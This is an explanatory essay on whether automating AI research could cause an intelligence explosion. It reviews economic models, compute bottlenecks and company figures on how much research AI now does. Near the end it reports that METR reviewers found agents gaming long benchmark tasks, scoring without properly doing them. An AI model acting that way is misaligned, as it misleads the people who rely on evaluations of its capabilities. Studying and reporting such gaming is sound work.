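Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from today's pace, but a company that had just automated its research would probably start faster. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. AI systems produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so this output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost about as much to run as present systems do.

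Adding researchers wouldn't speed up research in proportion, because they would get in each other's way and compete for the computers they needed for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to allow for this. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900. They then simulate software progress many times, holding computing power fixed and drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they consider plausible. Three of these quantities matter most.

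One is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden put it between 2 and 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. In one of their calculations, the pace rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.3 and with their speed to the power 0.5:

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

Davidson and Houlden also draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers imply a tenfold speed-up in software progress. The researchers' estimates of the gains from particular changes, such as fewer bugs, together imply a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

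The estimate of r starts at 1.4, a figure from computer vision. It doubles to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and rises to 4 to account for improvements made after training. It then falls to 3 because the company would have no growing supply of computers for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so an error in any of them could reverse the conclusion.

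Forethought gives a roughly 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. This figure follows from the range Davidson and Houlden chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. That puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1, where progress accelerates. The 60 percent therefore reflects their judgement about r, and the simulation adds no evidence for it.

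The third quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. No software could make a basic calculator think like an expert, but it is hard to say where between a calculator and a data centre the limit lies. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. They estimate that matching human learning would make training between a hundred and a million times more efficient. Human learning could itself be improved on a lot, since people have short lives and often poor teachers. Overall, they allow for gains of between 6 and 16 factors of ten, each factor worth about a year of recent AI progress, and call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

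In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress then stops accelerating and starts to fade, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance for more than ten years. These are years of total progress, about half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software, so software alone would have to make about six years of software progress to equal three years of total progress. This 60 percent is different from the 60 percent chance of acceleration, because a big enough initial jump can produce years of progress within one year even if the pace then falls.

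Suppose that r is 0.8 and the initial speed-up is eightfold. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Doubling the number of parallel researchers raises the pace much less than twofold, which makes changes in speed more gradual than in the simple model:

2^(0.3 × (1/0.8 − 1)) ≈ 1.05

Each doubling therefore takes about 5 percent longer than the last. If we ignore the limit, the company gets about 19 doublings in the first year, compared with four at the recent pace. That is nearly five years of software progress in one year. Progress slows throughout the year, but by the end a doubling still takes only about a month, which is three times as fast as before automation.

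With r at 1.2, the same formula makes each doubling only about 3 percent shorter than the last. So near Davidson and Houlden's central guesses, most of the speed in the first year comes from the initial jump, and whether r is above or below 1 matters more for how long the fast progress lasts. They don't put much faith in their specific numbers, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of r.

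### How long a generation takes

A company has to build and often train a new AI system before using it. The simple model leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately sped up the search for the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the delay changes which kinds of growth are possible. The generation time, as he calls it, is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build.

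Suppose that every generation takes three months. The first new system is twice as capable as the original, the next is four times as capable as that one, the next eight times, and so on. Capability rises 1,024-fold in the first year, after four generations, and about 69-billion-fold in two years. Growth keeps accelerating, but capability is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of generations can have passed and each has brought a finite gain.

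Now suppose each generation takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes three months, the next six weeks and the next three weeks. Infinitely many generations then fit into six months. Even if each adds only the same amount of capability, the total passes every finite level before the six months are up. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a similar case in 1985. If computers did the work of doubling their own speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and their speed would become infinite after four years.

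A generation time that approaches zero is necessary for this, but it has to shrink fast enough. If the nth generation takes 3/n months, the first few take 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months. A thousand generations take about 22 months and a million take about 43, and there is never a date by which infinitely many have happened. Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve shoots up to infinity, exactly when two conditions hold:

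- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

Neither can make up for a failure of the other. With a fixed three-month generation, no gains are large enough to produce an asymptote.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth means growing by a constant percentage each month. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but would never become infinite.

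Economists' models tend to miss this class because of the equations they start with. In the simple model, the speed of improvement is a power of S, and every power greater than 1 produces an asymptote. Ord gives a different equation for the capability A:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes somewhat more productive as the total grows. If A starts at A₀, the solution is

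A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

so that even the exponent grows exponentially. In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. Once each generation takes some minimum time, it is the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

In Ord's example with enormous gains, the average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 1, then 0.75, and keeps shrinking towards zero, while the generation time stays at 3 months. Someone who watched only the doubling times might conclude that infinity was approaching, so Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times too. The choice of measure can also mislead. If a machine's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but this means only that it does certain tasks perfectly.

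An r above 1 today is limited evidence about an asymptote, because the conditions for one depend on the whole future course of the process. Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning an agent's tools may take seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and fast loops will probably run out of gains if the slow parts stay the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened the generations, become a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and then level off at some limit.

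I. J. Good's word "explosion" fits that course of events well enough. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and he warns that growth that never reaches infinity could still be dangerous. If automation made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI, even before full automation, already contributes enough to its own development for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

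Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If 1 percent more fertilizer gives 0.3 percent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. In a chain of effects, the elasticities multiply. If 1 percent more wheat brings in 0.5 percent more income, 1 percent more fertilizer brings in 0.15 percent more income.

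In the main AI loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is essentially r, except that Cunningham and colleagues count computers as part of research effort. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale.

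The remaining number is how much an extra point of capability adds to research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Given the other two values, progress accelerates only if an extra point adds at least 15 percent to research effort.

For a rough comparison, they take Anthropic staff's report that AI had made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

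4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent a point. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms then adds about 0.6 percent to research effort, which produces a further 0.6 percent improvement in algorithms. The next turn adds about 0.3 percent, and the whole series comes to about 2.4 percent. AI is making progress faster than it would otherwise be, but the loop isn't strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and if the second came within the last four points, the recent return would be about 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has shown that the second doubling was that recent, but Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting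 stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list puts recent algorithmic progress at ten times a year instead of three. That would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would be high enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The conclusion that the threshold has not yet been reached is therefore reasonable but not secure.

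This finding is consistent with Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r above 1, which apply to a world where AI does all the research. In that world, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce, so the other two elasticities multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. Today people still do much of the research, and better software doesn't increase their number. The loop could therefore be too weak now but become strong enough as automation spreads.

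Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's computation to almost nothing, the other still uses half of the original total, so overall efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration like this a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, confined to improving algorithms and similar tasks whose results are easy to check.

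Revenue adds further feedback loops, because more capable AI earns its developer more money, which the developer can spend on computers and data that make the next system more capable. In the simplest version of the model, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would need another 0.4 from the economic loops to sustain acceleration. The combined process could therefore keep going even if the software loop would fade on its own, but it would be slower because manufacturing computers takes time.

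Companies could learn much more about how strong the software loop is by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measuring each team's progress. They admit that this would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

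## What could slow the loop down?

The simple model of self-improvement has only one input, research effort, and better software increases that effort once AI systems do all the research. Real AI research also needs computers for experiments, data to learn from and time for training, and for now it needs people for the tasks that AI can't do. If any of these stays scarce while the number of AI systems doing research grows, progress could slow even when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

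### Computers for experiments

A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers, but no more computers than before, would have a very long queue for experiments. Good researchers could make up for some of the shortage by choosing experiments carefully or learning more from small ones. But many promising ideas in AI fail when tested, so the researchers would still need to run experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using 2 percent more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, like gas and electricity for heating houses, and complements when it is below 1, like taxis and drivers. A taxi firm that keeps hiring drivers without buying cars soon gains nothing from the extra drivers.

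Say that research depends equally on thinking, T, and experiments, E. The standard formula for research effort is

F = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of T × E. The table shows how research effort changes if a company does more thinking but runs no more experiments.

| σ | With 100 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | unlimited |
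| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

So a shortage of experiments can cap the pace of research and still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works through a case like the 0.83 row and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At that pace, a year of progress would take about 12 days.

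Chan and colleagues suggest that extra researchers would matter a great deal, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many. This argument doesn't work if thinking and experiments are complements. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold cut in thinking lowers research effort by 82 percent, but a tenfold increase raises it by only 82 percent.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They show that if σ is above 1, a software-driven intelligence explosion still requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But if improvements did get easier to find, a fixed group of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which they find fairly implausible.

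They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at whether companies used more computing per employee when computing was cheaper relative to wages:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is the computing a company uses for research, H is its staff, w is the wage, and p is the price of computing. The slope was 2.58, which would make computing and researchers strong substitutes.

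Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ really is about zero, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more of these large experiments.

The same history can produce both results. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if computing could replace researchers. But the largest training runs also grew enormously. If useful experiments have to grow with them, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments.

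Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate of 2.58 dropped to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike 2.58, is below 1, though only by about one standard error. And if total computing were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

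A lot therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the computing power of one large run. This helps today, but a million AI researchers would soon use up those thousand experiments, so they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it improves the experiments and the largest runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws as evidence that people can already extrapolate from very small runs. But a scaling law predicts how one design improves with size. It is harder to predict which of two designs will be better at a size nobody has tried, since some, like the transformer, show their advantage mainly in large runs.

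Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, in which σ is exactly 1. They estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. The returns to adding AI researchers alone are then only a third of r, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and about 0.6, and progress fades. When they estimate r from OpenAI's staff and computing since late 2022, instead of from counts of published papers, they get about 0.96, which falls to 0.32 when divided by three. Both results count against a software-driven explosion. But today's spending reflects how much computing matters at today's mix of computers and researchers, and is weak evidence about a world with a thousand times as many researchers. If σ were even moderately above 1, computing would matter less and less as the number of researchers grew.

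In an essay published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would test this more directly. One is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and count the innovations each group finds. They also propose testing whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still do well in large ones, and running experiments that distinguish gains due to better data from gains due to better algorithms. They don't expect even this to resolve the debate. Testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing as the largest training runs, and very few organisations have that much. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested looking instead at the real tasks that AI would have to take over, and at what stands in the way.

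### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them go a hundred times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 hours and goes about nine times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only ten times faster. Automating more of the work would help much more. If AI made 99 of the hours go a hundred times faster, the project would take just under two hours, about 50 times faster than before.

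Economists call tasks that slow down the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied their effect on the American economy. They found that machines' productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers', so the economy gains when a task passes from people to machines. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, nearly all their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did.

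They then simulated a future in which automation spreads through both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but very gradually. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. The first 75 years look very similar whether machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, or people keep a few tasks forever.

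*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reaches a very different result. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation with software research fully automated and 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. In the model, weak links don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

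The disagreement is largely about how fast automation will go. Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on decades of automation by technologies such as combine harvesters and payroll software, whereas Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI. Neither approach provides much direct evidence about AI research. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry was automated. The six-year simulation assumes that AI can do all of software research, which someone worried about weak links would doubt. Chan and colleagues cite the working paper as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but two of its four authors also co-wrote their paper, so it isn't an independent check. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks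 would hold research back.

The 100-hour project helps show what "fast enough" means. If AI does its share almost instantly, the speed-up doubles each time the remaining human work halves. So research can keep getting faster if AI keeps taking over a steady proportion of the remaining work. If automation stalls at 90 percent, perhaps because AI can't choose good research directions, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

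### Training time

Some delays would remain even if AI did every task and had plenty of computers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the software's current quality limits the progress that extra researchers can add at once. His equation is more realistic than the simple model but harder to estimate from data.

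Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required developers to train a new model from scratch, they could complete the loop only about four times a year. They can avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient, and could keep making them shorter.

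However, a company can't use the full gain in efficiency both to shorten training and to improve the model. Suppose its last model took three months to train, and new algorithms then make training ten times as efficient. The company could train an equally good model in nine days, or train for another three months with the equivalent of ten times as much computing. If it split the gain evenly, it would train for about four weeks with the equivalent of about three times as much. Training runs can keep getting shorter while models keep getting better, but only if efficiency rises fast enough to allow both.

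Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these delays would constrain the loop. A three-month wait would slow an intelligence explosion, but Ord's example of fixed three-month generations shows that it would not rule one out.

### Data

Developers have relied heavily on internet text and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system that is better than they are.

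Developers have found a way round this in mathematics and coding. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. Much of AI research suits this method, since an AI system can change a training program and measure whether the next model trains faster. Biology often doesn't, because an experiment on living cells may be slow, expensive and hard to interpret. Researchers don't yet know how far skills learned from checkable problems carry over to fields like biology.

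If skills learned on checkable problems carry over poorly to other work, that might do more to limit what AI is good at than to stop the loop. AI could become superb at AI research while remaining mediocre at medicine. But parts of AI research are also hard to check. Researchers can easily measure whether a change shortens training, but it is much harder to tell whether a new line of research deserves two years of work. If practice on checkable problems doesn't teach that kind of judgement, a shortage of data will also limit AI's ability to do AI research.

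It is also unclear how much past progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill say they might think a software-driven explosion less likely if most of it did. Existing studies can't separate the effects of data and algorithms very well, because they rely on models whose developers changed both at once.

### Cheaper AI and better AI

The simple model treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption as implausible. A company that halves the cost of running its best model can run twice as many copies, but every copy still fails at the same tasks.

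Tadepalli therefore splits progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows down the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks, so each gets less AI labour.

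Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computers to run the equivalent of another 100,000, but AI can do only 90 percent of the tasks. If σ between tasks is 0.5, Tadepalli's formula for total research becomes

R = 1/(a²/X + (1 − a)²/L)

where a is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour and L is the number of human researchers.

| | Research, in equivalent human researchers |
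|---|---|
| Starting point | 55,000 |
| AI becomes ten times as efficient | 93,000 |
| Human-only tasks fall from 10 percent to 1 percent | 101,000 |
| Both | 926,000 |

Either improvement alone less than doubles the amount of research, but the two together multiply it by almost 17.

Progress then depends on two kinds of returns instead of a single r:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

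capability returns = rate at which human-only work shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and the lower one sets the long-run pace.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which puts the efficiency returns at 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability using the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 50 percent of the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The capability returns come to 3.45.

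AI seems to be learning new tasks fast enough to sustain an explosion, while the cost of running it seems to be falling only just fast enough. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases, and the condition on running costs was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

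The capability result is probably too optimistic. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and the research tasks that take longest to automate may have neither. The 60 percent figure also comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included all the tasks longer than an hour, the figure would have been about 30 percent, and the capability returns would have been about 1.4.

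Estimates of efficiency progress vary even more. One study found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell more than threefold a year. Another counted only the improvements that help equally at every scale and found a total gain of about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. With that figure alone, the returns to efficiency would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade quickly. The figure is probably too low for companies that already train at a very large scale, where the other improvements work well. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model.

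The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so an explosion could be less likely than calculated. But it assumes AI never does every task, and it counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency. Both assumptions could overlook ways for progress to accelerate.

### How well supported is each limit?

The shortage of computing for experiments is the best-supported limit and the one researchers have tested most directly against the behaviour of AI companies. The most encouraging estimate was near 1 in one of its own checks. Revenue could ease the shortage through the economic loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but an explosion that had to wait for new computers would no longer come from software alone.

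Slow gains in efficiency come second. Several groups have measured these gains, and Tadepalli's central estimate is very close to the threshold, but the measurements vary too much to show which side of it we are on. Training time comes third because long training runs certainly exist, but nobody has shown that they would do more than limit how fast the loop runs.

Sound arithmetic and evidence from the rest of the economy support the case for weak links. It is still weaker than the case for training time, because nobody has identified an essential part of AI research that AI will be unable to learn. A shortage of data has the least support as a limit on AI research, because so much of that work produces its own feedback. It is a much stronger reason to expect slow progress in fields such as biology.

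## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

How soon any of these limits matters depends on how much of the research AI systems already do and how much this speeds it up. Outsiders have had little evidence about this. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from companies. These releases mostly concern how much of the work AI does, because that is easier to measure than how much faster AI is improving.

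### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. People wrote only part of the remainder, which also includes lines by Claude that Anthropic's software failed to attribute to it and lines that other programs generated automatically.

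Anthropic also has a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so most of the work was still done under close human direction. Nothing reached AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

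According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of AI's contribution. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, the 26 percent is too high, though a constant bias could not by itself produce such a steep rise. Written records may also miss some of the most important human work, such as a conversation in which two researchers decide to drop a project.

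OpenAI says in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

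The definition sets no minimum success rate for the intern and no limit on how much help it may have. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well its agents did on tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. This hardly refutes the claim, since human interns need help too, but it means that researchers were still doing part of the work on tasks counted as successes for AI.

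By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In May, the agents' total running time was still less than the time people worked. An hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, because several agents may try the same thing and some of what they produce is discarded. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

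### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose Marta, an engineer at an AI company, writes 1,000 lines of code a week. She starts using an AI agent, which writes another 4,000 lines a week for charts and small tools that she wouldn't have bothered to make. AI now writes 80 percent of her code, and she produces five times as much code as before. If the charts and tools don't help with her main project, she will finish it on the same day she would have without the agent.

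Now suppose the agent writes 80 percent of the code Marta used to write herself. She works 40 hours a week and used to spend 12 of them coding, so this saves her 9.6 hours, but she spends 3 hours instructing the agent and checking its work. Her 40 hours of work now take 33.4, so she is about 1.2 times as fast. If she had spent 36 hours a week coding, with instruction and checking growing in proportion, she would be about twice as fast, though AI writes 80 percent of the code in all three cases.

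Marta's charts resemble a real case. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that otherwise would not have happened, so the fixes were useful but didn't save the company four years of work.

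Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies about research. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and found that under all the standard economic models he tried, coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A simple version of such a model shows how eight can shrink to about two. If coding has a weight of 0.4 in research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives

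8^0.4 ≈ 2.3

times the research. But if half of today's code is padding or optional extras, the useful code has risen only fourfold and the result is 4^0.4, or about 1.7. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

Asking the researchers is another way to estimate the speed-up. The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. They were asked how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That wording excludes most of the charts, but respondents had to imagine how they would be doing without a tool they use all day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that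 by October, staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considers the October polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

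Experiments are more reliable but harder to keep up to date. METR (2026) found that open-source software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. In a later trial, developers from the same group took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain the most from AI may have dropped out of the experiment. The trials show that a speed-up can be much smaller than users believe, but they don't show how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic, who have better models and vastly more computing power.

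### What AI systems can do on their own

Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizon, which covers what AI can do without human help. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon usually reported is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. An agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours or do everything a person can do in that time, because the figure applies to tasks like the ones in the test.

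Anthropic uses METR's figures to show how fast the horizon has grown. Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The estimated doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, so the horizon now grows eightfold in a year instead of 3.3-fold. The estimate changed partly because METR changed the test. *METR Time Horizons* explains that the 2026 version has more long tasks and leaves out some flawed ones. METR had suggested earlier that progress might have sped up in 2024, but based this on only six models.

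The longest horizon estimates are unreliable, mostly because METR is running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks on which the agent often fails. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what the tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 12-hour estimate a range of 5 to 61 hours, a gap equal to 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's reviewers also judged that at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, because agents had found a way to score without properly doing the task.

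The 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, was only about an hour and a half when the 50 percent horizon was 12 hours. The 80 percent horizon is probably more relevant to somebody who wants to leave an agent alone overnight.

Anthropic has tests that look more like its own research. In one, it gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect real training to speed up this much. The test does show that Claude is better than people at improving something when the goal is fixed and each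 attempt gets a score.
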